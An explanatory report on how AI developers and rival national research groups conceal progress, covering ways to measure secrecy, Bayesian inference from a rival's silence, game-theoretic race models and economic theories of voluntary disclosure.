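# Secrecy among AI developers and foreign researchers: how well capable groups hide their progress

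## What is kept secret, and what silence tells an outsider

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish some of what they learn and keep the rest secret, as do national research communities. What each group discloses matters to the others, because they all act on guesses about their rivals' progress, and those guesses can be badly wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might run an effort to build human-level AI, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Several of the project's scientists later came to believe that it had lacked caution mainly because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

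A laboratory that has trained a model that can do something no public model can, or has found a way to train models at half the cost, must decide whether to publish. If three rivals already have the result, publishing gives away little and wins some credit, but if none of them has it, publishing may save them a year of work. The laboratory can see only that its rivals have published nothing on the subject, and it must decide how much weight to give that. Foreign rivals, which for a laboratory in Beijing include the American ones, pose the same problem at a greater distance.

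### Five things a group can hide

A group can hide that a project exists. It can also hide its capability level (what its best system can do), its methods (the architecture, data and training procedure), its weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which anyone who has them can run) and its resources, such as chips and money. In practice, a group can keep some of these secret while revealing others.

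A company may hide the existence of a model. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Customers could use the cheaper models every day without learning that the large one existed. A company may also announce that it is training a new model but keep its capability level hidden by giving no results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes the most advanced unreleased models as especially hard to assess.

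The pattern reverses for methods, where developers show what their models can do but withhold how they built them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Most published tests of what their models could do, but they disclosed least about subjects including training data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Developers can also withhold a model's weights. In 2025 anyone could pay to use OpenAI's o3, but nobody outside the company could download it. A company can also release a model's weights without disclosing the resources used to train it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose flagship model is open-weight (free for anyone to download), disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

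Revealing one of these secrets can also reveal others. A developer that releases a model's weights shows that the model exists and lets outsiders test what it can do, but does not show how the developer made it or how much it cost. For example, thousands of people have run the open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that sent American technology shares down in early 2025, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* still treats the accuracy of its headline training cost as an open question. Resources are probably the hardest of the five to hide at scale. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them.

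### From training run to release

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins as a huge set of weights with arbitrary values. In initial training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This can take months on many thousands of chips. Next, in post-training, the developers refine the model for particular tasks and train it to use more computing power when it works out an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international team of experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from this later stage. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards if the tests show they are needed, and releases it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully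 help novices develop biological weapons.

Staff can use the model well before the last of these steps, which creates two delays. The release lag is the time from when a group has a capability to when outsiders can use it, and the disclosure lag is the time from that same point to when outsiders know about it.

OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it publicly in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law. The company has said that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. Ordinary testing can cause a lag of that length, so the lag does not prove concealment.

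Release normally ends both lags at about the same time, because companies publish test results with a model or shortly afterwards. But if a company publishes scores for a model that nobody outside may use, the disclosure lag ends while the release lag continues. A leak has the same effect. The company itself may also not know what its model can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models in internal use, finds it unclear whether companies test these models as thoroughly as the ones they release.

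The lags matter more because companies can use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can use its best model to speed up its own research, so its private choices determine what it releases later, and when.

### Measuring discipline

A group is disciplined to the extent that it reliably keeps secret what it has decided to withhold from outsiders. There are at least three ways to measure this, all with serious faults.

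One way to measure a group's secrecy is to list the relevant facts and count how many it has disclosed. Wan and colleagues do this with 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a stricter test, since the team carried over only nine indicators unchanged. A larger problem is that the count mostly reflects policy. A company with a score of 15 has chosen to disclose little, but the score doesn't measure whether it could keep the other facts from a determined rival.

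Another way is to ask how long secrets last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this. Let N be the number of people who know a secret and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The expected rate of fatal leaks per year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the secret is out after t years is L = 1 − e^(−φt). Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals:

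| Case | People counted as knowing | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000004 |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis patients untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000004 |
| FBI's faulty forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest of these rates is about sixty times the lowest. For an AI company with 1,000 informed employees, the formula gives a 0.4% chance of exposure within a year at the lowest rate and about 20% at the highest. The head counts are also uncertain. Grimes used the agency's entire staff for PRISM, but says that far fewer would have known of the programme. Secretive organisations practise compartmentation, restricting each secret to the staff who need it, so N is usually much smaller than the payroll and p for each person who knows is correspondingly higher.

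The most important measure of secrecy in a race is whether rivals learned the secret, but it is also the hardest to apply because a successful spy has every reason to keep quiet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence between AI powers, expects intelligence agencies to obtain details of rival projects quietly, in which case a foreign government may know what the public does not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events that facilitators saw in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. However, the rules give teams cyber powers, so the finding is better evidence of what players think natural than of how often such thefts happen.

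### The secrets nobody can count

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that its keepers have fully kept to this day, however many such secrets exist. Without knowing how many exist, nobody can work out what share of secrets comes to light.

This distortion leaves a record made up mostly of recent secrets that came out quickly and old ones that lasted. Suppose that companies begin 100 secrets in the same year and that ten come out in each following year. After three years, an observer would know about 30 secrets, all of which lasted three years or less. Without data on the 70 still being kept, the observer could easily conclude that companies cannot keep secrets for long. Long-lived secrets eventually become known when archives open or old participants talk, but by then they are decades old and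 come from organisations quite unlike a present-day AI company.

Grimes concedes that estimating leak rates from exposed cases may make them too high. He replies that his other assumptions, such as the inflated head counts, lower them. That is true, but he cannot show that the two errors are of similar size, because his sample contains no secrets that were kept.

Secrecy also hasn't necessarily failed when a secret comes out. Hagen notes that many secrets need to hold only until they have served their purpose. A company that wants a six-month head start gets it even if the story breaks in month seven, although a historian would count the case as a leak.

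Selecting cases by something other than exposure partly solves the problem. For example, a researcher could take every model that a company released and ask how long the company had each one beforehand. This would include secrets that were kept until release as well as those that leaked, but it would miss any model that the company never released.

### What silence is worth

The laboratory whose rivals have published nothing can use Bayes' rule to interpret their silence. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies this rule to people who decline to answer. The odds that a claim is true after a silence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of silence if the claim is true to the probability of silence if it is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same.

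The laboratory might put the chance that a given rival has the capability at 20%. Among 100 such rivals, 20 would then have it and 80 would not. This example assumes that rivals without it are always silent. If those with it stay silent 90% of the time, 18 of the 98 silent rivals have the capability, or about 18%, so a rival's silence barely changes the laboratory's estimate. If those with it stay silent only 20% of the time, 4 of the 84 silent rivals have it, and the estimate falls to about 5%.

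A laboratory deciding whether to publish usually cares whether anyone else has the result, so the last column below gives the chance that at least one of five silent rivals has it, assuming the five are independent.

| Chance that a rival with the capability stays silent | Estimate for one silent rival | At least one of five silent rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 45% |
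| 20% | 5% | 22% |

Silence is informative only about groups that tend to leak. An observer who learns from exposed secrets misses the ones that were kept, and so will overestimate how often groups leak and read too much into their silence. If the true chance that a group keeps its progress hidden is 90% and the observer believes it is 20%, the observer's estimate of the chance that a single silent rival has hidden progress will be about a quarter of what it should be.

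Silence is somewhat stronger evidence the longer it lasts. A group that has a 20% chance of letting a secret out in any year, and has held the capability for five years, has only about a one-in-three chance of having kept it secret. Five years of silence would lower an outsider's estimate that the group has the capability to about 8%, compared with 17% after one year. But few AI capabilities worth hiding are five years old, so in practice the silence has lasted months and is weak evidence even about fairly leaky groups.

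The assumption that a rival without the capability always stays silent also fails in some settings, especially when somebody asks. Suppose that a rival without the capability denies having it half the time and otherwise declines to comment, while one with it never lies and declines to comment 90% of the time. A refusal to comment then raises the estimated probability that the rival has the capability from 20% to about 31%. Young and colleagues explain such inferences by the speaker's motive. A speaker who would like to make a claim, but cannot safely lie, stays silent when the claim is untrue. A company that stays silent although it wants investors to think it is ahead therefore probably has nothing to show, while one that would rather seem harmless but will not deny a report probably has something. In their main experiment, 325 British participants judged a fictional politician who ignored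 a question about tax reforms. They drew inferences of this kind, more strongly when the politician was well placed to know the answer or was speaking where lying was illegal. Judging a politician is different from judging a foreign laboratory, but the reasoning carries over. The speaker's knowledge matters for laboratories too, because a company may not have tested its own model.

How well a group keeps a secret depends on what its members stand to gain by talking. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. If nobody has exposed a supposed conspiracy of this kind, that is some reason to doubt it exists. Dentith argues that silence justifies only weak doubt, because the costs and rewards of talking change with circumstances and because successful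 concealment would also explain the missing evidence. In AI, there are incentives both to disclose and to conceal. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned leaks by insiders, a culture of boasting and the commercial pressure to sell as obstacles to secrecy. But half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

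An outsider needs to estimate how often a group that has a capability keeps quiet about it, and no single kind of evidence is enough for that. Formal models can show how beliefs about rivals should affect a decision to race or to publish, but they need those beliefs as an input. Experiments and war games show how people decide when they cannot see the other side. Historical cases, such as the physicists who stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, can be studied from start to finish, but they predate AI companies. The companies' own publications, the models they have held back, and the known leaks and thefts are direct evidence of how well companies in China and the United States keep secrets today, but this evidence has the gaps described above. Chips, electricity and spending are harder to hide, and outsiders can use them to estimate what a group could have built, which may be more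 than it has built.

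## Formal models of races in which rivals' progress is hidden

A developer that cannot see its rivals' progress may rush because it fears they are ahead, or take its time because it assumes they are behind. If rushing makes an accident more likely, which reaction prevails matters to everyone. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races since 2013. In the earliest, developers are usually safer when they know less about each other. In the two newest, hidden progress mostly makes restraint harder.

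### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

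A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which can make up for any shortage of skill when μ is 1 but rarely does when μ is 10.

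In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Armstrong and colleagues look for this equilibrium under three conditions.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its risk is now higher by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e), or the teams choose complete safety if μ/(2e) is more than 1.

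If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. This condition is the closest to real secrecy, because a group usually knows roughly how capable it is but has to guess about the others.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the leader is barely ahead, it can take almost no precautions.

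Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. At full enmity, making capabilities public never helps and can nearly triple the risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but they also note that public knowledge is safer than secrecy when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as in the fourth row.

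Secrecy tends to be safer when skill matters more because only weak teams take big risks under secrecy. A weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which is unlikely. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes big risks if a rival is close behind, which happens much more often. Adding teams widens the difference. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% when capabilities are public, but lowers it slightly under secrecy, from 5% to 4%.

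The condition in which teams know nothing is hard to bring about. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 on the grounds that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A company that can now test its latest model against the previous one knows much more. For such companies, the useful comparison is between secrecy and openness, and the result in the race model depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

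### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a team with a slightly better programme often loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and found that it can reverse the result.

Their racers are two states. State i has research capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s. Its performance is k = x − s. Enmity, which they write as η, works as before, so the state's expected payoff is

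s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

The new part is the probability of winning:

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance wins. At m = 0, each side has an even chance whatever its performance. A performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1, 92% at m = 5 and over 99% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when a technology improves on an existing one. By that test, companies refining a known kind of model are in a more decisive race than companies looking for a new kind, though nobody has measured m for either.

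More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The simplest case is two states that know they are exactly level. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives each a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race and η is the enmity between the states. With enmity at 0.9, both take every precaution when m is below about 2.2. They choose a safety level of 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10, which means a 78% chance of disaster in the latter case.

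If the same two states know that one is well ahead, they compete less. At m = 10, a known capability gap of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to about 53%, and a gap of 1 lowers it to about 9%. The leader can then be careful and still expect to win, and the laggard would gain little by taking more risk.

When states publish their capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart take fewer risks, and those that turn out to be close take more. Secrecy prevents both effects. A weak state doesn't learn that it is hopelessly behind, so it takes risks in the hope that its rival is weak too, and if luck affects the outcome, it sometimes wins with a dangerous system.

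As decisiveness (m) falls, two evenly matched states that can see each other quickly add precautions, because a little extra performance no longer adds much to their chance of winning. Under secrecy, states add precautions more slowly, and weak, reckless winners become more common. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy is more dangerous than openness below about m = 6 and less dangerous above it. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.5 already wins 95% of the time, so in this example secrecy is safer only if a modest lead nearly always settles the race.

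This narrows the earlier result considerably. The curse of too much information came from assuming the most decisive race possible, and even then the effect can be small. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of about 49% whether capabilities are secret or public. With μ = 4 and the same enmity, the risk is 8% if capabilities are secret and 21% if they are public. Secrecy is therefore much safer only if the race is decisive and capabilities vary widely. The other part of the 2013 result still holds, since states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

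Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own choices, so it spends less on safety and the risk rises under all three information conditions. Several AI companies release powerful models every year, so this version is probably closer to their situation than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

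Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and so did not provoke rivals into racing.

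These cases show that the mechanisms can occur, but they are weak tests of the model. The researchers picked them to illustrate it. The missile case is also partly a contest over numbers of weapons, which the researchers distinguish from a race to invent something. And Khrushchev was bluffing, whereas states in the model can't send false signals.

### Restraint that depends on watching the rival

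Each team or state in these models makes one decision and then the race ends, so none can slow down for a while, see whether the others do the same, and speed up again if they don't. AI companies can do this, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for them to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

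Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, there is a chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

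Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, two level firms that have reached the safety line move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until safety research catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader at some point stops to let it. When level firms are too far above the line, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race even under the pacing strategy. Firms in this model therefore have to start holding back before safety has fallen far behind.

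Which strategy can last depends on how dangerous it is to cross the safety line. In the simplest case, the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the line. One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate of r = 3. As a multiple of a firm's current profits, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, and racing forever from the safety line is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Racing brings faster growth but adds the hazard to the discount rate, so it beats pacing only when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here, in which case neither firm will hold back for long.

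When the hazard is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here, both racing and pacing are stable. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth only 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Above 1.0, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

In the middle range, pacing requires a threat of retaliation. In one version, each firm keeps to speed g as long as the other does, and races forever if it sees the other go faster. This works only if the firms can observe each other's speed.

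### Why a longer lag makes cheating pay

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm hides each model for a fixed lag L before releasing it. Released models bring in the profits and cause the danger, so in this version the release lag and the disclosure lag are equal.

Suppose firms release models six months after developing them (L = 6), and a firm doing safety research progresses at half of full speed (g = 1/2). Two firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts racing in month 0. For six months its rival sees only models developed at the agreed speed. In month 6 the first model that is too advanced for that speed comes out and the rival starts racing too, but the models it builds from then on won't come out until month 12. From month 6 to month 12, the cheat's released models improve twice as fast as the rival's. After that both improve at full speed, so the cheat keeps a permanent lead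 of L(1 − g), which is three months of full-speed progress.

The punishment for cheating is a race, which the cheating firm enters with a lead. A longer lag before the rival detects the cheating gives the firm more time while the rival is still holding back and a bigger lead afterwards, but it doesn't change the value of pacing. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25 units of time, 0.395 with a lag of 0.5 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing when the lag exceeds about 0.61.

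The longest lag that restraint can survive depends heavily on the hazard. Solving the same equation at other hazards gives:

| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

These figures are in arbitrary units of time, not months, so the pattern is more useful than the exact values. If crossing the line is only slightly dangerous, seeing the rival clearly doesn't help, because both firms want to race anyway. If it is very dangerous, a firm holds back even when nobody would ever catch it racing. Hidden progress matters at the levels of danger in between, where firms hold back partly because they fear how the other will respond. Even with a short lag, it is always possible that both firms race, so shortening the lag allows restraint but does not guarantee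 it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR track it from inside the company. This would shorten the disclosure lag without changing the release lag. A rival would learn of a secret sprint within days and could respond before the lead grew.

The extension assumes that a hidden model earns nothing, causes no danger and does not speed up the firm's research. The last assumption probably understates the problem. If companies can use unreleased models to build the next ones faster, as some researchers expect, a firm that cheated for six months would gain more than the extension allows, and restraint would fail at a shorter lag. Such models would also be dangerous before release, which might deter some firms from cheating.

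### Not knowing whether a rival has stopped

A firm may also fail to notice that its rival has slowed down. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), models this case. Both firms develop at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The hazard comes from further development, so it disappears once both have stopped. The firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

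If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race always ends. Past a certain point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Either firm can therefore stop at that point and count on the other to follow.

With poor monitoring, news of a stop arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω. During the delay, the rival of the firm that stopped first pulls ahead, and the danger continues because the rival is still pushing the frontier. If the news is slow enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Other equilibria in which both stop still exist.

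In the paper's main example, the critical average delay is 15 units of time, even though the hazard is 1 and a disaster would arrive after one unit on average. News that slow has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still worth the risk because both firms having stopped is worth 10 times current profits, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. If both firms believed the stakes were like this, even very poor monitoring would be enough to justify stopping first. A smaller prize for stopping would require much faster news.

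Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a race more dangerous. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster news makes waiting for confirmation more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* shows how this can backfire when each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops. In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, two willing firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait and see, so neither stops and the race always ends in disaster. If news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly. When trust is this low, an agreement that improved monitoring only a little could therefore do harm.

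### Where the disagreements come from

The models differ in what rivals can't see. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states don't know how strong their rivals are. In the two 2026 papers, the firms know they start level but can't see what the other has done recently. It is therefore consistent to believe both that two close rivals would be calmer if neither knew how close they were and that they could keep an agreement only if each could check the other's speed. In practice, it is hard to reveal speed while hiding position, because an inspector who measures how fast a company is moving will usually find out where it stands.

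Whether the game is played once or continues matters just as much. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe the 2013 model as a static game, where everybody moves once. Information can change how much risk a player takes in either kind of game, but players can use it to reward restraint or punish cheating only in a continuing one, which is why Fudenberg and Koh find openness more useful.

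Enmity also affects safety, and companies might be able to change it. Bova and colleagues add a contract to the 2013 model under which the winner must give away part of any enormous profits. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. They find that firms rarely want to withdraw from such a contract, even after learning each other's capabilities. In the 2013 model, lower enmity also makes openness more likely to be the safer condition.

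Uncertainty about the technology has a different effect from uncertainty about rivals. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that racing would win. This agrees with the finding that less decisive races are safer. It also suggests that a breakthrough could make a race more dangerous by showing that the goal is within reach, even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead.

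All these models simplify the racers in ways that matter for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw both states' capabilities from the same range, and Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same lag. None includes a race between a group that keeps its secrets well and one that leaks, which is what many people fear about foreign laboratories. In the static models, capability is also fixed in advance, so a state can't catch up by spending more or by stealing. The players also can't choose how much to reveal, and studying that choice requires separate models.

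None of the models can show how dangerous secrecy is among actual AI developers, because that would require values for decisiveness, enmity, the hazard and the lag, and outsiders have begun to measure only the lag. When a model has several equilibria, the mathematics can't predict which one real companies would end up in. Only experiments can show whether people reason like the players in these models.

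The players in these models are also better informed than real ones. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range of possible values and how likely each one is, so their guesses are right on average. By contrast, the US Air Force believed by 1959 that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, but the Soviets still had only four in 1961. A state that badly mistaken would take risks that none of these equilibria predict, and most of the harm from secrecy could come from leaving such large errors uncorrected.

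## Formal models of the choice to publish or withhold

For decades, economists have modelled the choice of what to reveal, usually by a firm that knows more about itself than investors or customers do. Their theory starts from an argument that firms should give up secrecy voluntarily, and most later work explains why they don't.

### Why silence should unravel

Suppose every laboratory has a result whose quality lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each laboratory can either prove its quality without any drawback or say nothing, and each wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so every laboratory above 0.5 gains by publishing. The average among the silent laboratories is then 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average falls to 0.125, and the process continues until every laboratory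 except the worst has a reason to publish.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applied the idea economists call unravelling to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about his product is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

If AI laboratories behaved like this, an outsider could treat silence as near-proof of weakness. But the argument requires that proving quality cost nothing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Smith works through the case where disclosure costs a fixed amount c. In the example above, laboratories with quality below 2c would then stay silent, and none would publish if c were 0.5 or more.

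Unravelling also requires that outsiders adjust their response to every small change in their beliefs. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that a policymaker often has only a few options. If a government is deciding only whether to start a crash programme, a laboratory gains nothing by proving it has a result that would not change the decision.

### When outsiders can't tell hiding from having nothing

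Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might stay silent even when disclosure is free. Some managers have no information to disclose, and they can't prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones. An AI company that has not tested its model properly is in the same position as the uninformed managers, because it has no result to show whether the model is good or bad.

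Let p be the chance that a laboratory has nothing to report, and T the quality at which a laboratory with a result is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Outsiders who see silence are looking at a mixture. A fraction p of all laboratories have nothing to report, and their average quality is 0.5. Another fraction, (1 − p)T, are hiding results below T, and their average quality is T/2. A laboratory at the threshold is indifferent when its own quality equals the average for the whole silent group:

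T = [p × 0.5 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

When p is one half, this simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Laboratories with results above 0.41 publish and the others stay silent. For other values of p, the solution is T = √p/(1 + √p):

| Chance of having nothing to report | Laboratories hide results below | Share of all laboratories that are silent | Share of silent laboratories that are hiding something |
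|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

In this model, even a small chance that a laboratory has nothing to report lets many others hide their results. If only one laboratory in a hundred has nothing to report, one in ten stays silent, and nine-tenths of the silent ones are hiding something. Smith shows that the threshold for publishing is always below the average, so a laboratory hides only a below-average result and would publish an outstanding one. A foreign laboratory could still be secretly ahead, because a laboratory in a race may have good reasons to hide its best work.

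### Why a race can reverse the incentive

Dye limited his argument to information that affects a firm's share price but not its later earnings. A new training method is different because rivals can use it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, also by Dye, covers information whose disclosure reduces the firm's future income. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) identifies the assumption that fails in such cases, which is that a group would rather have outsiders know exactly how good it is than confuse it with others. Unravelling requires this preference, which groups in many settings don't have.

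Suppose instead that every laboratory has a result and loses a share k of its value by publishing, because rivals copy the method. If all laboratories are silent, outsiders credit each with 0.5. The best laboratory would get 1 − k by publishing, so when k is more than one half, even the best prefers to stay silent, and so do the rest. But universal publication is also stable at the same k. If outsiders assume that any silent laboratory has a worthless result, each does better to publish and keep part of the value. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a more general condition under which such full disclosure remains possible. When copying removes enough of a result's value, a field can therefore be open or closed depending on what outsiders infer from silence, and it could move from one to the other without any change in the technology.

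A disclosure also changes what rivals do. Smith distinguishes good news about one firm from good news about the whole market. If a firm shows that it has made great technical progress, competitors may cut back, which gives it another reason to publish. If it shows that demand is strong, competitors expand, so it prefers to keep quiet. An AI laboratory's high score on a hard test can have both effects, because it shows that the laboratory is ahead, which may discourage some rivals, and that the feat is possible, which may encourage others to try.

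Smith describes two models from 1990 in which a firm's choice to disclose depends on how a competitor might respond. In one, by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, an established firm wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. The firm discloses everything to please investors if the newcomer would probably enter anyway, but it may hide good news that could persuade a hesitant newcomer to enter. In the other, by Alfred Wagenhofer, better news makes a rival more likely to take action that harms the firm. In some equilibria of this model, firms disclose only moderate results, so both the weakest and the strongest firms stay silent. An outsider who assumed that silence means bad results, as in the simple unravelling story, would mistake the strongest firms for the weakest.

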